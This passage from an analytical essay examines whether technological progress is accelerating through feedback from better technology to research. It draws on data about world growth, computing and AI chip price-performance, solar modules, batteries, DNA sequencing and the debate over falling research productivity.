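Roodman is not fully persuaded. If population growth drives technology, slower population growth should eventually slow income growth. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820. More education and a larger share of people working in research could have offset this decline for a time. So could better research tools, which would be the kind of feedback at issue in this report. National income figures cannot separate these explanations.

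In the research equation, if the number of researchers keeps growing and technology still grows at a constant rate, the gain from technology to research must be below the threshold of one. In the leading economies, research effort has increased for a long time while growth has stayed roughly steady, which supports the third premise. The same record shows no sign that the gain has risen enough to speed up growth.

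A reader of Roodman's essay objected that there is little mystery in this, since the old model worked until people stopped turning economic progress into more children, and models of the early growth of anything tend to fail at some point. Roodman replied, in effect, that economists have no equally simple theory of why steady growth should last. Their standard models produce it only if they assume some input, such as population, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. If machines could do the work of researchers, output might once again buy more researchers, restoring the feedback loop that broke in the twentieth century.

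### Was the industrial revolution the explosion?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the technological singularity was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. By then, he argued, technology had grown unpredictably fast, shrunk distances and reorganised society around vast systems that no individual controlled, such as markets and bureaucracies.

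The growth figures fit this fairly well for the leading economies, where the growth rate of income per person roughly quadrupled during the nineteenth century and then stopped rising. For the world as a whole, 1918 is too early, because the population growth rate roughly doubled between the 1930s and the 1960s as modern medicine and farming spread. Shalizi's point also concerns how deeply life changed, which growth rates don't measure. If he is right, the acceleration was a single episode that ended, and the steady growth since then is its aftermath, though feedback may still contribute to it.

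### Growth in the 2020s

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 by Roodman's figures, which implies average growth of about 3.7% a year. The International Monetary Fund estimates that it grew slightly more slowly in 2024 and 2025, at a little over 3% each year, so there is no visible acceleration in the world total.

In the United States, the largest economy at the technological frontier, output per hour worked rose by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed, but productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next, so two good years are weak evidence of a new trend. Productivity also grew at a similar pace from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, when firms were adopting computers and the internet, but growth then slowed.

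## Whether computing hardware has accelerated

Computing has a much better historical record than the world economy, because engineers measured many of the machines while people were still using them. In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published data series on information technology, many going back more than a hundred years. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series and concluded that progress had been roughly exponential. Nagy and colleagues analysed the same data five years later and found that every series had accelerated.

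### Six series of records

Koh and Magee measured what a technology does, regardless of its design, so one series can include both punch cards and optical disks.

| Task | Two measures of it | Technologies in the series |
|---|---|---|
| Storing information | amount per unit of volume; amount per dollar | punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Sending information | bits per second through a cable; the same per kilometre and dollar | single, coaxial and optical cables |
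| Computing | instructions per second; the same per dollar | mechanical calculators, then machines built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, and all six contain only record-setting values. Nagy and colleagues fitted the Box-Cox family of curves and allowed for correlated errors. A hyperbola fitted every series better than an exponential did, by a statistically significant margin.

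All six tests ended in rejection, but they are closer to three independent tests because the measures come in pairs that share many of the same devices. Records can also exaggerate acceleration if historians find more machines from later years.

Nagy and colleagues also tried two other accelerating curves, a broken line with one breakpoint and a double exponential. The broken line scored better than the hyperbola on the Bayesian information criterion in five of the six series, all except bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six. The differences were too small to rank the curves with any confidence, but their forecasts diverge widely within a few decades, and the hyperbola's singularity dates are too uncertain to use.

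Their appendix derives the hyperbola without any feedback from technology to research. Suppose an innovation needs many separate advances and is complete when the last one arrives. Let F(t) be the probability that it is complete by date t, and let the cost of the technology be −log F(t). If all the advances are certain to arrive by some latest date, F reaches one on that date, the cost falls to zero and performance becomes infinite. If there is no latest date, the same derivation gives exponential or slower growth. The derivation is a weak explanation of the acceleration because it depends on assuming a latest date, but it does show that a hyperbolic curve is not in itself a sign of feedback.

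### One break or a smooth curve

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles prices and speeds for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. It measures speed relative to a person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion, almost all of it after 1945.

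Nordhaus dates the main break in the trend to 1944, although the data are also consistent with neighbouring years. The best mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs then followed within a few years of one another.

The break in the trend seems to be real, although Nordhaus changed his method of measurement at almost the same time. He used the time needed for an addition up to about 1944 and broader measures of performance afterwards. But between 1900 and 1978 his index grew at very nearly the same rate as addition speed alone. He also checked the index directly by having a 1.7-gigahertz personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this test, compared with 410 billion times in the index.

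Kurzweil fitted a smooth curve to price-performance instead. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a double exponential. The computer scientist Jim Gray gives a third account in *What Next?* (1999), which divides the history into three exponential stretches. The next table converts all three accounts into doubling times for price-performance.

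| Year | Kurzweil's curve | Gray's three stretches | Nordhaus's estimates by decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.2 years | 7 years | no clear improvement |
| 1950 | 2.2 | 7 | 1.5 years |
| 1970 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1990 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 1.2 | – | 1.1 |

All three show computing improving much faster in 1990 than in 1920, but they differ on the path. Kurzweil's curve rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus finds no trend distinguishable from zero in that period. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the prices and speeds of only 12 reasonably reliable. Even the ranking of early machines is uncertain. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. Published estimates for early machines differ by up to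 a factor of three, far too little to explain a gap of 6,000, so the choice of machines probably matters more.

Nordhaus's figures don't fit a single break very well either. Progress slowed in the 1970s, for reasons he could not establish, and sped up again from about 1985. This second acceleration is almost as clear statistically as the one in the 1940s. Part of it may come from a shift toward smaller computers. The median computer in his sample was only about twice as powerful in the 1980s as in the 1970s, which suggests that many small computers had entered the sample. Small computers cost less per unit of performance. In the early 2000s, a standard supercomputer cost about 34 times as much per unit as a personal computer. A shift from large machines to small ones can therefore speed up measured progress considerably, even if neither kind improves any faster.

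Some measures show no acceleration after the 1940s. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) goes further and describes constant yearly improvement as the consistent long-term finding for individual technologies. It cites Nordhaus's study as support, which is odd given the break he found. The claim is more plausible for a single technology, such as the integrated circuit, than for computing since the mechanical calculator. If each new technology improves at a faster constant rate than the one it replaces, overall improvement accelerates even though no single technology's does.

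### When clock speeds stopped rising

Koh and Magee's data end just as progress in processors changed. For about thirty years, chipmakers had made processors faster mainly by making transistors smaller. A transistor that shrinks by 30% in length and width takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how to reduce each transistor's power in proportion to its area. A chip could then hold more transistors, and switch them faster, without getting hotter. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years.

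Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Very small transistors leak current, and running chips any faster produced more heat than affordable cooling could remove. Processors in ordinary computers still run at a few gigahertz, but would now exceed 6,000 gigahertz if the old trend had continued. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) notes that Kurzweil, in his 2005 book, used an industry forecast to project further exponential growth in clock speed, and that actual speeds fell far short.

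As transistors kept shrinking, more fit on each chip, and manufacturers used the extra ones to build several processors, or *cores*, on it. Eight cores can do eight separate tasks at once, but they finish a single task eight times faster only if a programmer can split it into equal parts that do not wait for one another. This limit is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. From then on, the measured rate of progress depended on whether people counted tasks completed per hour or timed a single task.

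In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They used standard industry tests of central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, and added graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel and now do most AI work. They state their rates in base-10 logarithms, so the 8.1% a year they give for recent GPUs is a gain in price-performance of about 21% a year. Their results convert to the following doubling times.

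| Performance per dollar | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, many tasks at once, whole numbers | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| CPU, many tasks at once, decimals | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| CPU, single task, whole numbers | 2.7 | 4.8 | no clear improvement |
| CPU, single task, decimals | 1.9 | 3.6 | worse by about 13% a year |
| GPU | – | 2.1 (from 2006) | 3.7 |

Improvement slows in every row. Leaving price aside, the speed of single tasks began to improve more slowly around 2005, while the number of tasks completed in a given time kept growing at the same pace until about 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that the decline in the fourth row may reflect demand from AI and other heavy users, and that pandemic chip shortages may have made it worse. They chose the 2005 breakpoint because Dennard scaling had just ended, and the 2015 one mainly to get periods of similar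 length, so 2015 itself has no special meaning. Their tests mostly cover powerful servers rather than home computers and phones.

Whether computing as a whole slowed after 2015 depends on how much of it had moved to GPUs. No one has good data on this, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If the GPU share grew from 1% in 2006 to 5% by 2022, combined price-performance doubled only every 16 years after 2015. If the share grew to half by 2022, the doubling time was 3.6 years, compared with 3.3 years in the decade before. In the second case, the shift to faster-improving GPUs masks most of the slowdown in each type of chip.

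Memory slowed as well. Muehlhauser and Rieber report that the capacity of a standard memory chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then took four years to double between 2006 and 2010. The price of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices then rose and stayed comparatively flat for the next few years. Storage was one of the three tasks in which Nagy and colleagues had found acceleration.

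### The dispute over Kurzweil's curve

By 2023, most analyses put the doubling time of price-performance at two to three years. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these analyses cover too short a period. Each computing technology improves slowly at first, speeds up and then flattens, so a recent trend may cover only the flat end of the GPU era, before a better technology replaces GPUs. The post instead uses a version of Kurzweil's longer curve, which it says had held for 123 years. This version gives a current doubling time of 0.93 years and a roughly thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with about tenfold under an exponential forecast.

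Several readers objected that no theory required a double exponential and that physical limits were close. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The post's author replied that the curve is about price, which can fall through mass production even if chips stop getting faster. That reply is fair but incomplete. Physical limits mean that the curve must fail eventually, but they don't establish that it had failed by 2023.

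The post's own data are more damaging, because they fall far short of Kurzweil's published equation, which gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. The best chip in the post's table, Nvidia's H100, provides 1.3 × 10^14 per $1,000, about a hundredth of that and roughly what the equation gives for 2017. Even one reader's more generous count for a cheaper chip, the RTX 4090, reaches only about a twelfth of the predicted value.

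The post's table lists the RTX 4090 at 83 trillion operations per second. The reader pointed out that this is the speed of its general-purpose circuits. Its specialised circuits can reach 1,321 trillion if they use very short numbers and skip some of the zeros. The higher figure is about 16 times the lower one, a difference equal to eight years of progress at a doubling time of two years. Anyone who uses the lower count for old chips and the higher one for new chips will see acceleration that isn't there.

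The post also claims that exponential forecasts would have been too low throughout the past century. Nordhaus's estimates contradict this. A forecaster in 1975 who extended the trend of the previous ten years would have expected price-performance to rise 38-fold by 1985, but it rose about ninefold. Another reader, a former chip designer, noted that the most recent hundredfold gains in price-performance took 6, 9 and 11 years, which suggests that the doubling time is getting longer.

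Three more years of data favour the exponential forecast. The post's curve required at least a ninefold gain between 2023 and 2026, while the exponential forecast, with a doubling time of two to three years, implied a gain of two to three times. According to Epoch AI (2026), which tracks trends in AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, a doubling time of 1.7 years and a gain of about 3.3 times in three years. A new kind of computer could still return progress to the old curve, but it would have to make up for the shortfall since about 2017.

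### AI chips since 2016

Most of the difference between growth of 49% a year and the 21% that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs between 2015 and 2022 probably comes from what was measured, rather than from a sharp recovery. Coyle and Hampton counted operations on 32-digit binary numbers for GPUs of all kinds. Epoch AI tracks the chips that AI companies buy, which have gained a great deal from specialised circuits and shorter numbers.

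A longer comparison supports this. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over the nine years between the two chips, that is also an improvement of 49% a year. Two chips are limited evidence, but they give no sign that AI chips improved more slowly before 2023 than after.

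Prices also reflect how much buyers are willing to pay. A steady profit margin, however high, doesn't affect the growth rate of price-performance, but a change in the margin does. One reader of the LessWrong post quoted Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2024, which show revenue of $61 billion and production costs of $17 billion. If competition forced Nvidia to sell at cost, price-performance would rise by a factor of 3.6, about as much as in three years of normal progress, without any improvement in the chips.

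The total amount of AI hardware is growing much faster than price-performance. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Sales are now growing more slowly. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at this rate, growth in total capacity will have to slow towards the same rate.

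Quarterly figures can be misleading. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the AI chips Broadcom supplied to Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful model. Such a switch will not happen every quarter, so the doubling does not imply sixteenfold growth over a year.

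### How much of the growth is money

The fastest-growing hardware figure in AI is *training compute*, the total computation used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for the most advanced language models, doubling every 5.2 months. A developer can increase it by getting more performance per dollar, spending more on chips, or running them for longer. If the chips stay equally busy, the growth factors for these three multiply to give the growth of training compute.

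Better price-performance contributes a factor of 1.49 a year, so extra spending and longer training runs must together contribute a factor of about 3.4. The split between them depends on how fast training runs have lengthened, and the next table shows it for three illustrative rates. The shares are based on the logarithms of the factors because the factors multiply.

| Yearly growth in length of training | Yearly growth in spending on chips | Share from cheaper computation | Share from longer training | Share from spending |
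|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.4-fold | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 20% | 2.8-fold | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| 50% | 2.2-fold | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth in every row, and higher spending for at least half. The figures are rough, partly because the price-performance estimate starts in 2023 and the one for training compute in 2020. Training runs cannot keep getting longer at the highest of these rates for many years. If runs took 100 days at first and lengthened by 50% a year, a run started five years later would take more than two years, and its chips would be out of date before it finished.

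The total computing power of chips sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Better price-performance contributes a factor of 1.49, and larger purchases contribute about 1.7. If spending and the length of training both stopped growing, training compute would grow by 49% a year instead of 400%.

This is why fast growth in training compute is poor evidence for the second premise, that feedback from technology to research has sped up progress. A company that triples its budget gets three times as many chips whether or not computers help anyone design better ones. In Jones's equation, the extra money makes an outside input grow faster, which raises the growth rate at any feedback gain, including zero. Kurzweil also relies on an outside input when he derives double exponential growth from rising spending.

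Better technology helps fund more hardware, because AI companies earn revenue from their models and spend much of it on hardware. Investors also provide money in advance because they expect revenue later. This loop counts towards the feedback gain only to the extent that the extra hardware speeds up research, and we cannot tell from hardware totals how large that effect is.

If AI or better computers were already speeding up chip design, price-performance should eventually improve faster. Spending on AI chips has risen sharply since 2023, but price-performance has still improved at about the same pace as in the previous decade. But a new generation of chips takes years to design and manufacture, so a recent improvement in research might not show up yet.

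### Before and after 2005

Up to about 2005, hardware data support the first premise of a subcritical explosion, that growth rates have risen. Price-performance barely improved in the age of mechanical calculators, but by the 1990s it was doubling about once a year. No plausible error in the early prices could reverse that comparison. The evidence that growth accelerated smoothly is much weaker, and Nordhaus's decade-by-decade figures look more like two jumps with a slump between them.

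The growth rate has not kept rising since then. Even the AI chips of the 2020s, with a doubling time of 1.7 years, improve more slowly than computers did from 1985 to 2005 on Nordhaus's figures. Improvement in general-purpose processors has slowed far more. The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain because measures differ across these periods, but if acceleration like Kurzweil's had continued, the doubling time would be about half what Epoch AI finds. Training compute has grown very fast since 2020, but at a roughly constant rate.

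The slowdown suggests that the feedback gain in chipmaking was below one over this period. Research effort kept increasing, so with a gain above one, progress should have sped up. A slowdown is still compatible with some feedback. Engineers could not design a modern chip without powerful computers, and progress might have slowed even more without them.

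## Other technologies and scientific research

Progress in computing hardware accelerated for much of the twentieth century and then slowed. Researchers in almost every field use computers, so if better technology were strongly speeding up research in general, other technologies should have accelerated too. If only computing accelerated, the cause could be a feedback loop within that industry or an unusual rise in its research effort.

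### Comparing many technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. It tested how well several formulas would have predicted later costs from earlier data. A formula in which cost falls exponentially over time did nearly as well as the best one. Computer hardware improved faster than most technologies, but its costs also followed an exponential curve.

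This is only weak evidence against general acceleration. The series cover 10 to 39 years, which is often too short to show gradual acceleration, and none of the formulas had a rate of progress that rises with time. Nagy and colleagues did find acceleration in their 2011 study of information technology, where most of the series ran for more than a century.

Christopher Magee and colleagues (2016) compared 71 measures of performance in 28 fields of technology. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that the yearly improvement ranged from 3% to 65%. Most of the measures are of performance per dollar or per unit of some other constraint, such as volume. For example, the power of piston engines per dollar rose by about 7% a year between 1896 and 1971, according to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017).

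*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), from Magee's group, tries to explain why the curves are exponential but the rates differ so much. In the model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which produces exponential growth. A field improves slowly if changing one component of its products forces changes in many others. The combinations eventually run out unless science supplies new basic ideas, so growth in this model also depends on outside input.

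Because the rates differ so much, a shift towards the fastest fields could make technology as a whole seem to be accelerating even if no single field has sped up.

### Progress with time or with production

The exponential formula is a general form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip. It makes the cost c of a technology fall at a constant rate m:

c = c₀e^(−mt)

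The best formula in the 2013 comparison was Wright's law. Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell as a power of the number already built. If x is cumulative production, the law is

c = c₁x^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), which is a 20% reduction when w = 0.32. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launches, estimates w at 0.34, so each doubling of the total payload sent to space has coincided with a drop of about 21% in the cost per kilogram.

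Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If x grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law makes cost fall at the constant rate wg, which is Moore's law with m = wg. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost all 62 series, and the measured values of w were close to m/g. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, when one law overestimates a future cost, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

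Under Wright's law, faster-growing demand makes costs fall faster, and lower prices raise demand further, creating a feedback loop. Suppose a 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%. If outside causes such as population and income alone would make production grow at a rate n, it actually grows at n/(1 − εw). This is the same multiplier as for research, with a gain of εw. At w = 0.32 and ε = 2, the gain is 0.64, and production grows at about 2.8n. But this loop runs through customers and factories, and it can speed up a technology that doesn't help any researcher, so it is not evidence of the feedback in a subcritical explosion.

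### DNA sequencing, solar modules and batteries

The next table shows how fast the amount a dollar buys has grown for three technologies known for steep price falls. The rates for solar modules and batteries are adjusted for inflation.

| Technology | Period | Growth in amount per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2007 | 53% a year | 1.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2007–2011 | about 450% | 5 months |
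| DNA sequencing | 2011–2022 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Solar modules | 1976–2005 | about 12% | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 2005–2019 | about 19% | 4 years |
| Lithium-ion battery packs | 2010–2020 | about 23% | 3.3 years |
| Lithium-ion battery packs | 2020–2025 | about 10% | 8 years |

The cost of sequencing a human genome began to fall much faster around 2007, but since 2011 it has fallen more slowly than it did before the speedup. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked costs at the laboratories it funds. Sequencing a genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, $7.1 million in October 2007, $7,700 in October 2011 and $525 in May 2022. The fastest decline began when the laboratories adopted machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel.

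NHGRI changed its calculation at the same time. It assumed that the old method had to read each part of a genome six times on average, while most of the new machines had to read it 30 times because they produced shorter fragments. It also assumed that laboratories using the new machines could rely on an existing reference genome. The cost of reading a million bases, the letters of DNA, does not depend on these assumptions and shows the same pattern. Biocompare's *Cutting the Cost of Sequencing* puts it at about $1,000 in 2004, $0.10 in 2011 and close to $0.01 some years later. The break is therefore real, and it fits how *The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends, as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each new method.

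Progress may have sped up again since 2022, when NHGRI's series ends, but the newer prices come from manufacturers and are hard to compare with NHGRI's figures. NHGRI includes labour, administration and the cost of the machines, while manufacturers usually quote only the chemicals and other supplies for a machine running at full capacity. Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022) reported that Illumina, the dominant maker of sequencing machines, claimed its new model would cut the cost to $200. *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024), from its competitor Complete Genomics, advertises a genome for less than $100. If that price were comparable with NHGRI's figures, the doubling time since 2022 would be about a year.

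Solar modules are the best evidence of a growth rate that rose. They cost about $106 per watt in 1976, between $4 and $5 in 2005, and $0.38 in 2019, all in 2019 dollars. Wright's law does not explain the change, because total installed capacity doubled about every two years both before and after 2005, but each doubling lowered the price by about 20% before 2005 and 30% after. A shortage of purified silicon explains part of the difference. It kept prices high in the mid-2000s, so some of the later fall made up for that delay.

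The change could also be due to chance. Given the yearly noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels, the two growth rates differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling modules for roughly $0.10 per watt. Including that price raises the difference to about 2.3 standard errors, but many of those factories were losing money, so the price fell further than the cost of production.

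In 2013, Nagy and colleagues extrapolated the 1977–2009 exponential trend in the cost of solar electricity to forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for home systems in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. Large plants cost about two-thirds as much, which implies a forecast of 4 cents for them. The International Renewable Energy Agency later put the world average for new large plants in 2020 at 5.7 cents. The cost of electricity therefore fell, if anything, more slowly than a constant rate implied, even though module prices fell faster than before.

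Battery prices are falling more slowly than they did in the 2010s. BloombergNEF, a research company that surveys battery buyers and sellers, found that the average lithium-ion pack cost more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, $137 in 2020 and $108 in 2025. Prices rose in 2022 because lithium and other materials became expensive. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik estimated that the price of individual cells fell by about 13% a year between 1991 and 2018. The 2010s look unusually fast by comparison, although the two series aren't fully comparable because packs contain more than cells.

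These cases do not show a general acceleration. Even the rise for solar modules is uncertain, and people chose to study all three technologies because they had improved so much. A more typical sample would probably show even less evidence of acceleration.

### Counting scientific papers

Scientific publishing accelerated over the long run. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, counted the references in recent papers by the cited work's publication year. They identified three phases of growth: below 1% a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, 2% to 3% until the period between the world wars, and 8% to 9% up to 2012. But scientists tend to cite recent work, and many old papers are no longer cited, so growth in cited papers overstates growth in published papers.

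In a later study, *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), Bornmann and other colleagues fitted exponential growth in separate segments to cumulative publication counts from four databases. Four or five segments fitted best, with breaks that roughly match events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. Growth averaged 4.1% a year over the whole period and about 5% since the early 1950s. A cumulative total responds slowly when the yearly number of papers changes, so this method can blur the dates of the breaks and makes short booms hard to see.

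Both studies support a rise in the growth rate of publishing since the eighteenth century. In the 2020 study, recent growth of 5% a year is only slightly above the long-run average, so most of the increase in the growth rate happened long ago.

Papers are also a poor measure of discoveries. Scientists can split one result into several papers, and universities reward them for publishing more. More scientists will write more papers even if each paper contributes less. For this reason, the best-known study of research productivity counts medical papers as a measure of research effort, not of results.

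### Eighteen times the effort

That study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Its four authors, among them the Charles Jones of the research equation, compare the rate of progress in a field with the effort behind it. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of graduates. Research productivity is constant if technology grows exponentially while the number of researchers stays the same, and falling if it takes more and more researchers to keep the same growth rate.

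The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a log growth rate of 35% a year. More than 30 chipmakers and equipment suppliers spent enough to pay for 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The table gives this and other results from the 2017 working-paper version. The exponent in the last column is the percentage by which research productivity falls when the technology improves by 1%.

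| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields, seed and pest research | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
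| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | – |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

The fall was not always steady. In cancer research, where Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved, output per paper rose until the mid-1980s. Each published clinical trial then saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people, compared with just over one year by 2006. They also followed companies listed on the US stock market, using growth in sales, market value or employment as a rough sign of new ideas. On average, research productivity in these companies fell by about 9% a year.

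Chips have the smallest positive exponent in the table, although their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. Each 1% of progress made further progress only slightly harder, but chip density grew so fast that these small effects added up quickly.

### What this implies about feedback

These results show that the feedback gain in chipmaking was below one, but not how far below. The reason lies in what the measure of effort leaves out. Suppose a laboratory replaces a computer with one that costs the same but is a hundred times faster. Its spending has not changed, so its measured effort hasn't either. Measured effort therefore corresponds to H, the outside input in the research equation, without the help A^s that researchers get from better technology. Putting both into the equation gives the growth rate

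g = δH^λ A^(−(β − λs))

The exponent that Bloom and colleagues measure (with λ set to 1) is therefore β − λs, which equals β(1 − k), where k is the feedback gain. It is positive if the gain is below the threshold of one, zero at the threshold and negative above it.

An exponent of 0.2 could mean that β is 0.2 and better chips do not help chip research at all, or that β is 1, s is 0.8 and the gain is 0.8. Both fit the data equally well. Falling research productivity therefore supports the third premise of a subcritical explosion, that the gain is below the threshold, but it does not show whether much of the growth comes from feedback.

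By the same equation, if effort had stayed at its 1971 level and λ is 1, the growth rate of chip density would have halved after about 15 years. By 2014, density would have risen about 1,100-fold instead of three million-fold. This is an extrapolation from a simple model, but it shows that a straight line on a logarithmic scale can depend on growing effort, so the line alone is not evidence that progress sustains itself.

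The exponent has a different meaning for crops, because higher corn yields do not noticeably help anyone breed better corn. The feedback gain within corn breeding is therefore close to zero. Breeders benefit from better computers and DNA sequencing, which come from outside their field, but their research productivity still fell. The negative exponent for cotton does not suggest a runaway, since cotton yields do not speed up research either.

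### The dispute over ideas and effort

In 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues objected in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the answer depends on what counts as an idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year with only 18 times as many researchers.

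Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim concerns exponential growth. This answers the objection as far as feedback is concerned. With an exponent of 0.2, the same research equation implies that each researcher adds more transistors than before but raises the total by a smaller percentage. The gain is below one whether progress is measured in transistors or in percentages.

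The objection is stronger against the claim that research productivity is falling everywhere. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth for crops but added years of life for medicine, because life expectancy has risen roughly linearly. Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields have also risen linearly. If researchers choose whichever measure of output has stayed steady, research productivity will seem to fall whenever effort rises. The reply was that linear progress despite exponentially growing effort makes the case stronger. That is true for exponential growth, but it doesn't make the sizes of the falls comparable between fields.

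Measuring effort is also difficult. The 18-fold rise in chip research shrinks to eightfold if each company's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents. Guzey and colleagues then make three further assumptions:

- Half of the remaining research had nothing to do with fitting more transistors on a chip.
- The average researcher became a quarter as productive as talented people moved into software.
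- Older, more bureaucratic companies made research twice as hard.

Together, these would turn the 18-fold rise in effort into a fall by half. Guzey and colleagues don't believe this, but offer it to show how fragile the estimate is. Bloom and colleagues asked in reply whether anyone thinks the world had as many chip researchers, adjusted for quality, in 1975 as in 2005. They also argue that dividing spending by wages already allows for less talented recruits, who earn less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay follows talent so closely. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned only about 22% more than the average male graduate in 1976.

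The size of the fall therefore seems much less certain than its direction. Choosing a different wage series matters little, since the yearly fall for chips in the 2019 online appendix is still 5.6% to 5.8%. The assumption about bureaucracy would not support a high feedback gain either, because if companies get worse at research as they grow, progress slows just as it would if ideas were harder to find.

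The result for the whole US economy is weaker because it measures progress by *total factor productivity*, the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital. Guzey and colleagues note that this fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Studies of single fields cannot make up for this weakness, because new fields keep appearing. For example, research on old sequencing machines could have run into diminishing returns just as a new kind of machine made sequencing a thousand times cheaper.

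The newest challenge to Bloom and colleagues measures ideas separately from growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked US patents to Census records covering all private-sector companies with employees. Research spending roughly tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. This ratio fell only among publicly listed companies, the group Bloom and colleagues had used. When a company doubled its research spending, its patents rose by about 20% in the late 1970s and about 39% in the 2010s.

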